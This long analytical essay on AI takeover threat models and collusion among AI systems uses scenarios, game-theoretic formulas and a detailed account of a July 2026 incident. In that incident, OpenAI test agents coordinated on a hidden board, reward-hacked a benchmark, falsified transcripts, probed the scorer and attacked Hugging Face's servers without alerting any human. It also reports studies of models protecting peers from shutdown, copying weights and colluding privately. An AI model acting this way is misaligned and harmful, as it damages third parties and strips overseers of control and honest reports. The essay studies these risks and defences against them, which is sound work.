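In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 works through people first. The scenario assumes that American and Chinese factories produce a million new robots a month by the end of 2028. On its figures, a robot economy with no human help would double in about a year, and one that traded with people would grow faster, so human partners would save the AI time. Today's world economy doubles in about 20 years. *AI 2027* supports its growth rate partly by noting that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, but it acknowledges that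 such growth is hard to predict.

Yudkowsky and Soares's route is faster. Scott Aaronson, reviewing their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on his blog, describes an AI that copies itself across the internet, builds robot factories and releases self-replicating nanotechnology. If such machines are possible and the AI can design them without much trial and error, it may have little need for human labour. A commenter on the review suspects that practical bottlenecks would get in the way, and objects that the story assumes a world much like today's, where nobody has developed better tools for controlling AI in the meantime.

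People may also develop better defences against biological weapons. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, suggests that cleaner air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3, and even a simple boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together these would reduce the number of people each patient infects about 18-fold. Such defences would matter most against an AI that attacks early and alone, because by 2030 in *AI 2027* the AI runs much of the industry that would make them.

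Secrecy is the least convincing part of the argument, and Yudkowsky and Soares partly concede this. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, they call the carelessness of Galvanic, and of humanity, one of the weakest points in the story. In *AI 2027*, older models do find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, and a whistleblower leaks the evidence to the New York Times. OpenBrain's oversight committee still votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, for fear of losing the race with China.

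An AI with a large enough advantage would not need to stay hidden, since nobody could stop it. But before it gained that advantage, people might still be able to turn it off.

Carlsmith thinks people may well be able to avoid giving any single AI a decisive advantage. His optimism depends on powerful AIs keeping one another in check, but if several of them are misaligned, they could become partners instead. This defence against a lone AI may therefore leave people exposed to several AIs acting together.

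### How each partner changes the odds

A misaligned AI that could attempt a takeover might still have good reason not to. Carlsmith compares the AI's best plan for seizing power with its best alternative, such as continuing to do its job. The AI's choice depends on how satisfied it is with that alternative, how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, how badly it wants to avoid failure, and how likely it is to succeed.

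He gives the example of an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of getting away with it, but even if she succeeded, she would have to leave her old life and go on the run. Plenty of people who would like $10 million would still turn this down.

A formula makes the effect of partners easier to see. Let S be the value of success to the AI, after subtracting whatever it dislikes about the methods. Let F be the value of failure and N the value of its best alternative. If the AI weighs outcomes by their probability, it should rebel only if its chance of success, p, is high enough:

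p > (N − F) / (S − F)

Carlsmith doesn't assume that AIs reason this strictly, and the numbers here are only an illustration. If N is 0, F is −1 and S is 4, the AI needs a chance of success above 20%. If it has to share the gains equally with one partner, S falls to 2 and the required chance rises to 33%. With three partners, S is 1 and the AI needs a chance above 50%.

Partners might also refuse. Suppose an attempt has a 90% chance of success if everyone needed takes part, and each partner independently has an 80% chance of agreeing. An AI that can act alone has a 90% chance of success. If it needs one partner, the chance falls to 72%, and if it needs three, it falls to 46%. That is below the AI's 50% threshold, so it would do better to keep working.

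We can see from these numbers why a decisive strategic advantage is so important to the traditional case for worrying about AI. If success is nearly certain, the AI can ignore how bad failure would be. If it also has many ways to succeed, it can probably find one that avoids anything it is reluctant to do. Even a slight preference for ruling the world over its best alternative is then enough for it to attempt a takeover.

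Copies of the AI are much better partners than the example suggests. They are likely to make the same decision, and if they share a goal, they don't have to divide the gains. A plan that needs three copies might still have nearly a 90% chance of success and a threshold of about 20%. Their similarity can also hurt the AI's chances, because if one copy refuses, the others probably will too.

Models from different companies are more like the independent partners in the example. They are less likely to be misaligned in the same way, and an alliance between them would probably involve a deal that leaves each with less. Carlsmith adds that anyone who predicts such an alliance should explain why the AIs would prefer it to a deal with people. In the 2026 scenario, Agent-4 and its ally choose a deal partly because their odds of takeover are low.

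AIs could also rebel without helping each other. They wouldn't have to negotiate or share the gains, but if a takeover required all of them to rebel, they would have to do so at around the same time. Otherwise, people would have a chance to stop the first AI before the next one started.

A plan that needs more partners is less likely to succeed, but partners beyond the number it needs can improve its chances. In Christiano's cascade, the first few AIs to rebel face poor odds, and each one that joins improves the odds for the next. A takeover that requires thousands of systems could therefore begin with a handful if the others expect it to spread.

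| Scenario | Partners needed | Step that fails without them |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Millions of copies, and usually people | Outnumbering humanity from servers that nobody can switch off |
| Christiano | Most other advanced AIs | Getting past the AIs that guard against rebellion |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Possibly none, or copies if the AI is not one unified mind | Working on many machines at once |
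| *AI 2027* | Copies, a successor, officials, workers and a rival AI | Gaining weapons and factories without a war between the AIs |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | A Chinese AI and host governments | Gaining enough power to force a deal |
| Cotra | Copies, later models and unwitting staff | Growing from a small rogue deployment to control of the company |

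## What did AI agents gain when they found one another?

The incident behind Cotra's forecast took place in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. Each agent in the test was one instance of a model, with tools for acting on a computer. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

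OpenAI and METR each published an account on 26 August. OpenAI's is in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. METR's is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which Cotra wrote with a METR colleague and Redwood Research's chief scientist after six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked from the board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and chains of thought.

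### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are broken because the specified flaw can't be used to reach the flag.

The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. OpenAI found that these 198 made up only 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents that could finish their task had little reason to look for help.

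OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on the test from 7 July and gave some enough budget to run for days. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had trained the research model to persist and to collaborate with other agents. It also ran the test without many of the safeguards it applies to its products, to measure the models' full abilities.

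The agents could all install software from the same internal package store. Nobody had designed the store to hide one user's activity from another, and the agents used it to pass messages. An agent had already left a note there on 12 May, during training, asking others to upload a file it was missing, and by late June agents were using the store to share ways of reaching the internet. On 4 July their activity overloaded the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and then resumed testing.

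### From a request for help to an attack

Some agents set up a small message board on the afternoon of 8 July. At about 23:00 UTC, PHASEONE10841, an agent that hadn't seen that board, started another, which became the main one. The agent had concluded that its task was impossible and asked the others for ideas. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

Within hours the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which gave them the correct flag for every task. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed the scorer would check each agent's transcript and fail any agent that had got its flag without solving the task. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag this way.

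OpenAI's scorer made no such check. According to METR, the agents could have had a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, they spent the following days trying to fool the check they expected.

On the morning of 9 July, about ten hours after the board opened, a new agent introduced itself. It had the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. The founder posted its notes for the new agent and passed on its research. The new agent decided to delegate rather than try to own everything. It put agents to work on three approaches: swapping the target software for an easier version, falsifying transcripts, and interfering with the scorer.

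The attack on Hugging Face began as a side project. PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset there that might contain useful records of earlier test runs, and asked whether anyone had login details. On 10 July another agent found 14 working credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board.

At about 04:40 on 11 July, the same agent extracted private data from a Hugging Face server. A second agent reproduced the result and shared it, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. At about 16:00, an agent called JAN183411 ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and it soon became one of the attack's main coordinators. More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board took part, though some may have joined only briefly.

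OpenAI reports that agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, that it had found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

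At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. The investigators identified 11 leading coordinators of the attack, and all of them had gone by early that morning. Nobody has explained why. The agents had not been discussing a shared deadline, so the investigators suspect an outside process ended the runs.

The attack slowed after that but did not stop. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face counted 7,677 actions by the attackers on 11 July, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. Agents were still taking database credentials on the afternoon of the 12th, and they copied source code early on the 13th, the day Hugging Face shut them out.

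When an agent working alone is cut off, its project normally ends. But here the credentials and instructions were still on the board, and a new coordinator was active by the 13th. The work also passed to another of OpenAI's internal models. OpenAI says that on 19 July, agents running on that model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in the store and used them to regain administrator access to it.

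### Owners, holds and vetoes

The board gave agents much of what a handler gives a spy, but the agents had to run it themselves because no intelligence service supported it.

The successor sent hundreds of assignments. These made up about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, falling from close to 20% at first to about 5% as other agents took over the attack on Hugging Face. Agents that received work often passed parts of it on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received an assignment that traced back to the successor.

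*Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) describes a hierarchy based on merit, though an agent's remaining budget seems to have mattered as well. The founder handed over to an agent that could run for longer, and agents with little time left were the usual candidates for risky experiments.

To avoid interfering with each other, agents named an owner for shared work. They posted HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO to block a proposal. This sometimes worked well. One team had agreed that a single agent would maintain a file they all depended on. When the file vanished and its owner did not respond, a teammate looked up what the team had done in a similar case, announced a countdown and waited for objections. None came, so it uploaded a backup. The owner later returned, thanked the teammate and did not change the file.

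Other agents followed the procedure in name only. One posted a riskier plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and then went ahead.

The agents also had trouble knowing who was speaking, because anyone could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, which let readers check who had sent them. By the end of the day, 19 agents had posted the keys needed to check their signatures and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

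An instruction from another agent on the board could override an agent's own doubts. OpenAI describes an agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped because nobody had authorised it to harm a real company. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on, although the second had no more right to give it than the first did.

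### What a lone agent could not have done

The investigators judged that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone:

- It built easier versions of many of the target programs and got them into the shared store, although it never managed to have the test use them.
- It obtained information about how the scorer ran.
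- It developed tools for falsifying transcripts, and improved them over several days.
- It maintained shared internet access and an automatic system for tracking when the agents' environments reset. Near the end of the period it gained administrator access to the store.

METR cautions that the investigators could not tell how hard each of these milestones was without more experiments, and that they found it difficult to say how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

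It is hard to separate what the group did from what its members could have done alone, as the falsified transcripts show. On 9 July an agent announced a way to falsify part of its own transcript and posted a package that others could reuse. At least three agents seem to have managed something similar before then, so a single agent could apparently find such a method on its own. One of the three stopped running about 22 seconds later, probably because of a fatal mistake. The investigators found no sign that the other two had posted an easy-to-use version, which may be why their methods did not spread.

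After the announcement, at least a dozen agents worked on the technique and nearly a hundred reproduced it. On 11 July, others removed its main limitations. In this case, the group helped by spreading a discovery and building on it quickly.

The evidence is clearer for experiments that a lone agent could not run. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, before scoring begins, so it cannot watch its own work being scored. An agent called 49903 realised that an agent could get round this by arranging for a message to reach the board during scoring. The sender would never see the result, and it might fail its task if anything went wrong.

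Several agents near the end of their budgets tried this on 9 July. A few succeeded but learned little except that it was possible, and interest faded. The successor later revived the project and appointed leaders, who recruited other agents that were about to finish. Early on 11 July, one of these recruits, which about a dozen agents had offered to help, sent back the beginning of the command that runs the scorer. Later agents used this fragment to design more precise experiments.

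That was a small gain for so much effort, but it removed one of the strictest limits on a single instance, which makes it so hard to poison a future model's training data alone. One agent could now make an attempt and its partners could adjust the next one.

Some experiments were likely to make the agent running them fail its own task. The group wanted to know whether disabling an agent's target program would make the test load one of their easier versions. If it didn't, the agent would have no way to get the original back. One agent was approved for the test only on condition that it accept "permadeath". Another promised to take part, then tried to put it off for two hours. A third agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that it was already poisoned and that the information would save hundreds. The reluctant agent's reasoning suggests it gave in.

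The group could also learn from an agent's failure. On 9 July an agent called 53927 volunteered to try to force its environment to reset. It announced the experiment and never reported back. Within minutes the others concluded that 53927 was permanently lost and warned everyone not to repeat the test. An agent that tried this alone would also have been lost, and the next one could have made the same mistake.

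Many of the volunteers had little to lose by making these sacrifices, because they believed they were poisoned and therefore had little chance of passing. One of them reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." In Carlsmith's terms, their best alternative was worth almost nothing to them.

Agents that still hoped to pass could be more careful. Agent 49903, which had first suggested sending messages during scoring, prepared a more ambitious version for its own run. It removed this version minutes before submitting because it estimated that the risk to its score outweighed the benefit. A misaligned AI might find volunteers harder to recruit than the successor did when there is more to lose.

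### Why agents joined the attack

The investigators had AI analysts classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment, between about 08:00 and 09:00 on 11 July. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
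| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents or strengthening the group | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the main reason was to understand the scorer. For about 30, it was to find solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail, and said the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

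Most of the agents therefore expected the attack to help with their own tasks. They could cooperate with little conflict, because a general way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible task. Rival AIs planning a takeover might have to divide what they gained, but these agents did not, since one agent's pass did not reduce another's.

The agents usually shared discoveries freely, even when this didn't help with their own tasks, so self-interest does not explain everything they did. The investigators did not notice any agent trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing. Explicit bargains were rare. In one, two agents each agreed to watch a file for the other, so that the work would survive if either crashed. Training may explain some of this sharing, since OpenAI had rewarded the research model for working with other agents in tasks where they could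 communicate.

The agents often recognised that they were going beyond their instructions, but none of them told a human. One noted that attacking outside systems was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The agents' ultimate goal was a passing score. OpenAI classes the behaviour as reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn the reward for a task. The incident is therefore weaker evidence about AIs that seek power, because an agent pursuing a good score has no obvious use for a company once the test is over.

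The methods the agents chose would also suit other aims, though. Two-thirds of the sampled agents showed interest in gaining infrastructure or credentials that the whole group could use. JAN183411 joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help. It reasoned that even if everything else failed, the records might contain something new, and that it had enough budget to help the wider group. The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances, because that was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI.

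### What the group got wrong

By 13 July, the agents had not found a general way past the scorer they imagined. Because so many of them stopped on 12 July, the investigators cannot say whether they would have succeeded with more time. OpenAI concluded that this work did not improve the agents' scores.

An agent that ignored the board's advice and submitted its flag would have done better. Agents spread this mistake through the board as readily as they spread discoveries. PHASEONE10841 told its successor about the strict scorer in one of its first messages, and agents sometimes warned newcomers not to look at their flags in case they became poisoned.

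The attack also rested partly on the successor's hope that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to the ones that ran the test, although it recognised that this was unlikely. It sent agents to look for a link. They found none, but by then they had broken into a real company.

The agents made many smaller errors. Some set off their own scorer messages by accident and had to apologise for the false alarm. Others saw patterns in a handful of environment resets and predicted when the next wave of resets would come. One persuaded several agents to hurry their experiments before a wave that did not come.

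The successor complained of "too many duplicate efforts", and agents also obstructed each other. One protested on the board that another agent's programs were blocking its queue and that the other agent had ignored its requests to pause. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD, and suspected that whoever did it was reckless or malicious.

These failures fit METR's earlier finding that agents are much better at software work than at strategic judgement. Having partners gave the agents more computing time and more discoveries to use, but did little to correct a false belief that nearly all of them shared, perhaps because most were copies of one model and had read the same paper.

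The agents did real damage to Hugging Face even though they made no progress towards their goal. A group that understood its situation better would have wasted less effort.

The conditions were also unusually favourable to the agents. OpenAI had started a huge number of similar agents at once, given many of them the same kind of impossible problem and connected them all to one store. The agents didn't have to create partners because others were already running. After the incident, OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and supporting software from its ChatGPT product. In some of these comparisons, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

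### The limits of the investigation

Most of the transcripts were too long for the investigators to read in full, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. One researcher jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*.

The AI analysts made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. For example, one agent gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code an innocent-sounding description, and the analyst didn't make clear that the description was deceptive. METR warns that the analysts may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were,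 and this warning applies directly to its list of milestones.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying to them, but they could not rule out that it had.

The records are incomplete. The investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain entries that agents falsified. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they might have missed more skilful falsification.

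OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential details from the published version. The investigators could not question the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. METR also acknowledges that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, but it stands by its conclusions.

Its comparison between the group and a lone agent is a judgement based on these records, since nobody tested one agent with the group's combined budget. With that budget, a lone agent might have reached some of the milestones on the list. The extra budget would not have helped with the scorer experiments, because the answer arrived only after the agent's run had ended.

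## Would other AIs join, stay out or inform?

An AI that learns of a plot by other AIs can join, stay out, or tell a person. Reporting the plot protects people much more than merely refusing to take part, because a plot can usually go ahead without one member, but a single informer can end it.

Nearly all of OpenAI's agents in the July attack were copies of one model, so their behavior is weak evidence of what a model from another company, or one with a different job, would do.

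### Drexler's six conditions

Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks developers can arrange AI systems so that conspiring isn't worthwhile. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which restates an argument from his earlier technical report, disputes the common assumption that several superintelligent systems would inevitably act as one. It lists six conditions that make collusion easier or harder. OpenAI's agents in July met most of the conditions that make it easier.

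| Condition | Easier to collude | Harder to collude | OpenAI's agents in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of AIs | Few | Many | About 1,200 |
| Effect of one defector | The plot can go on without it | The plot fails | The attack didn't need everyone, but an informer might have ended it |
| Similarity | Shared history and aims | Different histories, opposed aims | About 95% of the attackers were copies of one model |
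| Communication | Any AI can reach any other | Few, limited routes | An open message board |
| Decisions | Repeated, and visible to the others | Made once, and hard to observe | Days of work in view of the group |
| Shared knowledge | All of them know how they are placed | They lack this knowledge | They read the same board |

The first condition is the least convincing by itself. Drexler reasons that a larger plot has to win over more participants. In an online discussion of his argument, a commenter pointed out that dictators keep their inner circles small because a rebel in a large circle has more potential allies. Extra members hinder a plot if any one of them can ruin it, but mostly strengthen it if it can survive defectors.

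Drexler would therefore have several different AIs criticise each answer, so that any of them could expose a false answer. Other AIs would compete to propose better answers. Each would have only the connections and information its task required. Developers could also run a fixed model on every problem with no memory of earlier ones, which would give the AIs no chance to build trust or punish any AI that betrayed the others. Without a shared clock, they would struggle to time a joint move.

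Many of these measures have ordinary commercial benefits, since rival proposals improve answers and critics catch mistakes. Drexler would organise large projects in a similar way. Some AIs would propose plans, people would choose between the plans with advice from competing AIs, specialised agents would do the work, and others would check it and report to people.

He claims only that some arrangements of AIs would defeat collusion, so an example of AIs colluding under other arrangements doesn't refute him. But developers would have to choose the right arrangements, and they are instead making it easier for AIs to communicate. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) notes that the leading companies' products now let long-lived agents message one another and share files. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, with a group of around 10,000 agents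 that could exchange messages.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected Drexler's argument in the same discussion. He expects 20 AIs to find a way to cooperate if all of them would gain from it and they are much cleverer than the people who set them against each other. Each AI could predict how the others would reason, while people would understand the AIs too poorly to join the bargain. The AIs' aims could differ, as long as they weren't directly opposed.

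In one example from the discussion, two AIs each want to control the future, and people will shut both down unless they cooperate. Each AI values its own control at 1 and any other outcome at 0. If they cooperate and then toss a coin for control, each has an expected value of 0.5, compared with 0 if they are shut down.

The AIs lose this reason to cooperate only if each considers the other's victory as bad as its own would be good. The coin toss is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, the same as a shutdown. Yudkowsky accepts that AIs with exactly opposite aims might betray each other, but he doubts that developers know how to make such AIs.

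This example leaves out the possibility that one AI informs on the others and survives. Another commenter raised this possibility, arguing that people would stop using any model they caught in a serious deception. So an AI that expects one of the other 19 to tell the truth has a reason to tell it first. The AI may also be unable to distinguish a real opportunity from a test.

Yudkowsky concedes that relatively weak AIs might fail to cooperate with each other. He asks how people would use them to prevent a disaster when stronger ones arrive, perhaps six months later. Drexler would have them design defences, plan strategy and stage mock attacks to give the defenders a head start. Yudkowsky thinks it would be safer to confine a single AI to a narrow technical problem and sound an alarm if it starts thinking about minds, because AIs that spy on each other have to think about deception all the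 time.

Both therefore accept that people might stop moderately capable AIs from colluding. They disagree about whether this would still work on much more capable AIs and whether it would give people enough time. Neither offered experimental evidence.

### A reward for informing

*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) is an online discussion of Vitalik Buterin's essay on defending against an AI takeover. One commenter asked why a misaligned AI would side with other AIs when it could inform on all of them and take a reward from people. Another favoured offering such deals but doubted they would reliably prevent a takeover.

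Much of their exchange was about whether people or misaligned AIs could make the more believable offer. People have courts and contracts that they intend to keep using, and only a few people would have to agree to pay. AIs that plan to break the law can't rely on those institutions, and each knows that the others are willing to lie. Revolutionaries often turn on each other after they win, for much the same reason.

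The sceptical commenter replied that the AIs would not have to trust each other's promises, because they could arrange for each to keep enough power after the takeover to defend its share. *AI 2027* describes a deal of this kind between the American and Chinese AIs, with chips gradually replaced under inspection.

The reward needed to persuade an AI to inform depends on what the AI wants and how likely the plot is to succeed. Suppose an AI values complete control at 1 and would split the gains equally with one partner. If the plot has a 10% chance of success, taking part is worth 0.05 to the AI, so a reward worth slightly more than that should be enough. If the chance is 90%, the reward must be worth more than 0.45. These figures ignore what the AI would lose if the plot failed, and including that loss would make informing more attractive.

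An AI that gains little from each extra bit of wealth might inform for a modest sum in either case. One that wants as much of the universe as possible would need an offer that people are unlikely to make before it would inform. The sceptical commenter thought it less than 50% likely that people would offer AIs a large share of all future resources, even to prevent a takeover.

People would also have to understand the tip. It is fairly easy to prove that a model tried to copy its own weights, but people might be unable to judge a dispute between two superhuman AIs about whose design for a successor would leave people in charge. Misaligned AIs could favour plans that are hard to explain for this reason.

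The commenter who raised the idea of informers eventually agreed that superintelligent AIs would be competent enough to make useful deals with each other, and that people might not be. Rewards for informing therefore seem most promising early on, while plots are still likely to fail and people can still check what an informer tells them.

*Breaking the Secret* (2026) proposes an automatic reward for informers in groups of robots. Every agent pays a deposit as a guarantee of honesty. An informer stakes a further deposit, which it loses if its report proves false. If the report is true, the informer receives a sum equal to the deposits of all the agents it exposed, and the operator recovers the money by confiscating those deposits. Exposing ten agents pays ten deposits, so agents have more incentive to betray larger plots.

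The colluders could respond by all stopping at once, making a true report look false so that the informer pays the penalty. To discourage this, the scheme relies on collateral that the colluders have posted within their own group. It also assumes that the agents care about the money, which a misaligned AI might not.

### Models that protect other models

An AI might refuse to inform on another AI even if nobody asked it to keep quiet. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 study by researchers from Berkeley and Santa Cruz, tested eight models from American and Chinese companies, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. The researchers told each model about its past interactions with another AI, but never told it to protect that AI.

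All eight models sometimes protected the other AI from being shut down, against the user's instructions. They put deliberate errors in their answers, disabled shutdown processes and pretended to comply when they expected to be watched. Some copied model weights to another server. The highest rate was 99%. Models were most protective of AIs that had cooperated with them, but they also protected some they recognised as uncooperative.

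According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), models also inflated other models' performance reviews. Many companies are starting to use one agent to supervise and assess another, and the supervisor may not write an honest review if it expects a bad one to get the other agent shut down. This could weaken Drexler's plan, which depends on AIs criticising each other's work.

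Shielding another AI from shutdown is very different from joining it in a takeover. A model might object to the shutdown but still report a serious crime by the other AI. If shutdown is what it objects to, developers might get more honest reports by promising to store an offending model's weights rather than delete them.

The presence of another AI also made models more likely to resist their own shutdown. Testing a model alone could therefore underestimate how likely it is to resist shutdown in a group.

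### Giving two agents a private channel

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) looked at whether ordinary models would start to collude if they had the chance. Groups of agents shared a task, such as dividing up software jobs or arranging transfers of hospital patients. Each agent controlled some of the decisions, and the agents discussed the task over several rounds before acting.

The group's assigned goal has a score, F. Let x* be the set of decisions the agents reach in normal operation, and x the set they reach when some of them deviate. Those agents count as collusive if they reduce the score by at least a chosen amount, Δ:

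F(x*) − F(x) ≥ Δ

The researchers describe an agent's loyalty with a number, λ. The agent acts as though it is maximising (1 − λ)F + λG, where F is the score a loyal agent would maximise and G is the score for a hidden goal. A loyal agent has a λ of 0, and one that cares only about the hidden goal has a λ of 1. The researchers call it unprompted collusion when agents behave as if λ were above 0 without being instructed to pursue a hidden goal.

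To test for collusion, researchers gave two agents a secret channel alongside the public one. They tried 19 models, measured how much the pair gained from the agents' decisions, and had an AI judge read the conversations. Most of the models showed some tendency to collude without being prompted to.

The researchers' example of an unprompted message is mild, however. In a classroom exercise, one agent tells another that it will copy the posters and suggests that its partner take a different job so they don't duplicate work. This looks like ordinary teamwork, except that the rest of the group can't see it. A drop in the group's score could also come from poor planning. An agent instructed to collude wrote a much more suspicious message, proposing to nudge the others into the heavy poster work while it played a prank on the teacher.

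Nakamura and colleagues also found what they call "collusion on paper", in which agents planned to collude but often didn't act on their plans. So an AI that agrees to join a plot may be an unreliable partner, either because it changes its mind or because it can't carry out its part.

The threat of exposure seems to be a weak deterrent. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes tests on agents that make market decisions. Telling them that someone would monitor their behaviour, their thoughts or both generally made their collusion slightly less severe. But agents with an indirect prompt to collude did so significantly more when told that someone would monitor their thoughts.

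### Refusing without reporting

The most direct evidence on whether AIs would inform on each other comes from Zarov and colleagues, who trained the model Avalon-M1-Mini to work in organisations of up to nine agents. One agent acts as chief executive and hires the others. All the agents share the same weights, and training rewards them only for the group's result. At ten points during training, the researchers put the agents through three scenarios, with 30 runs of each.

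| Scenario | Response to the harmful act | Reporting early in training | Reporting at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control from a human committee | None of 2,400 agents did it | All runs | At most 7% of runs |
| Signing a doctored safety report | At least 99% of engineers refused | 68% of engineers | 53% of engineers |
| Joining a cyberattack | No agent joined | 77% of runs | No runs |

The agents kept refusing to do harm but mostly stopped reporting it to people. In two of the three scenarios, reporting fell early and stayed low. In the safety-report scenario, it fell to 36–38% and then recovered, so the change over the whole of training was not statistically significant.

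The researchers based the cyberattack on the July incident and had other agents press the tested agents to take part. Until late in training, an agent considered alerting the human evaluators in nearly every run. By the final test, this had fallen to 70% of runs.

Zarov and colleagues suggest that the agents became insular because training never rewarded them for reporting to outsiders, but they did not test this explanation. They compare this insularity to human bystanders leaving others to act. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes the broader point that a group can lack a safety property that all its members have. Here, every agent could pass a test of whether it would join an attack, and the group would still let someone else's attack go ahead.

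The same training made the agents less willing to depend on each other. In one game, each of eight agents could take a guaranteed four tokens or join a hunt that paid more but failed unless at least six took part. The share that chose the hunt fell from 98% to 56%, and groups succeeded in an average of 1.47 out of three rounds, down from 2.97. Agents explained that too few others might join. A takeover attempt could also fail if too few AIs joined, so agents that keep quiet about a plot may also be hard to recruit for it.

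The agents in July behaved worse, since most of those on the board joined the attack, and they were just as unlikely to alert a person. METR searched their transcripts for signs that an agent had considered doing so and found between three and six genuine cases. None of those agents sent an alert.

Some agents thought reporting wasn't part of their task, and others saw no way to do it. One recognised a serious security breach at Hugging Face and considered notifying someone, but noted that it had no user to tell. None of them looked for another way to report. A few instead raised the alarm on the message board, as if the other agents were the right ones to tell.

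Ethical objections restrained a few agents, but none of these objections reached anyone who could have stopped the attack. One agent concluded that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A third agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the second agent dropped the idea.

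Avalon's agents could report to an independent inspector-general in the takeover scenario, but they largely stopped doing so. Developers probably need to reward reporting in training as well as give agents someone to report to. Zarov and colleagues intend to try such rewards.

### How many partners before one informs?

Even if informers are rare, a big enough group ought to contain one. If each of n partners informs independently with probability p, the chance of at least one informer is:

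1 − (1 − p)^n

| Partners | Chance of an informer if p = 1% | Chance of an informer if p = 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% |
| 700 | Over 99.9% | 83% |
| 1,200 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

On these figures, an AI that needs hundreds of partners would probably be exposed even if 99 out of 100 would keep its secret. The July incident suggests that p, the chance that a given AI informs, can be lower than 1%. About 1,200 agents used the board and none informed. If they had decided independently, we could say with 95% confidence that p was below roughly 0.25%, because at that rate there would have been only a 5% chance that none informed.

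But the agents did not decide independently. Nearly all were copies of one model, so a reason for silence that persuaded one would probably persuade the others. They also read the same messages, so each could see that the others were continuing.

Suppose that in nine situations out of ten no copy of a model would inform, and that in the tenth each copy has a 10% chance of informing. Each copy's average chance is then 1%. If 700 partners each had an independent 1% chance, at least one would almost certainly inform. The chance that at least one of 700 copies informs is only about 10%, and adding thousands more copies would not raise it.

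This also makes the silence in July less informative. The model may have faced one situation in which it stays silent, repeated 1,200 times, and it might readily inform in a different one. Avalon's behaviour is consistent with this. At the end of training, 53% of its engineers reported the unsafe product, while nobody reported the cyberattack.

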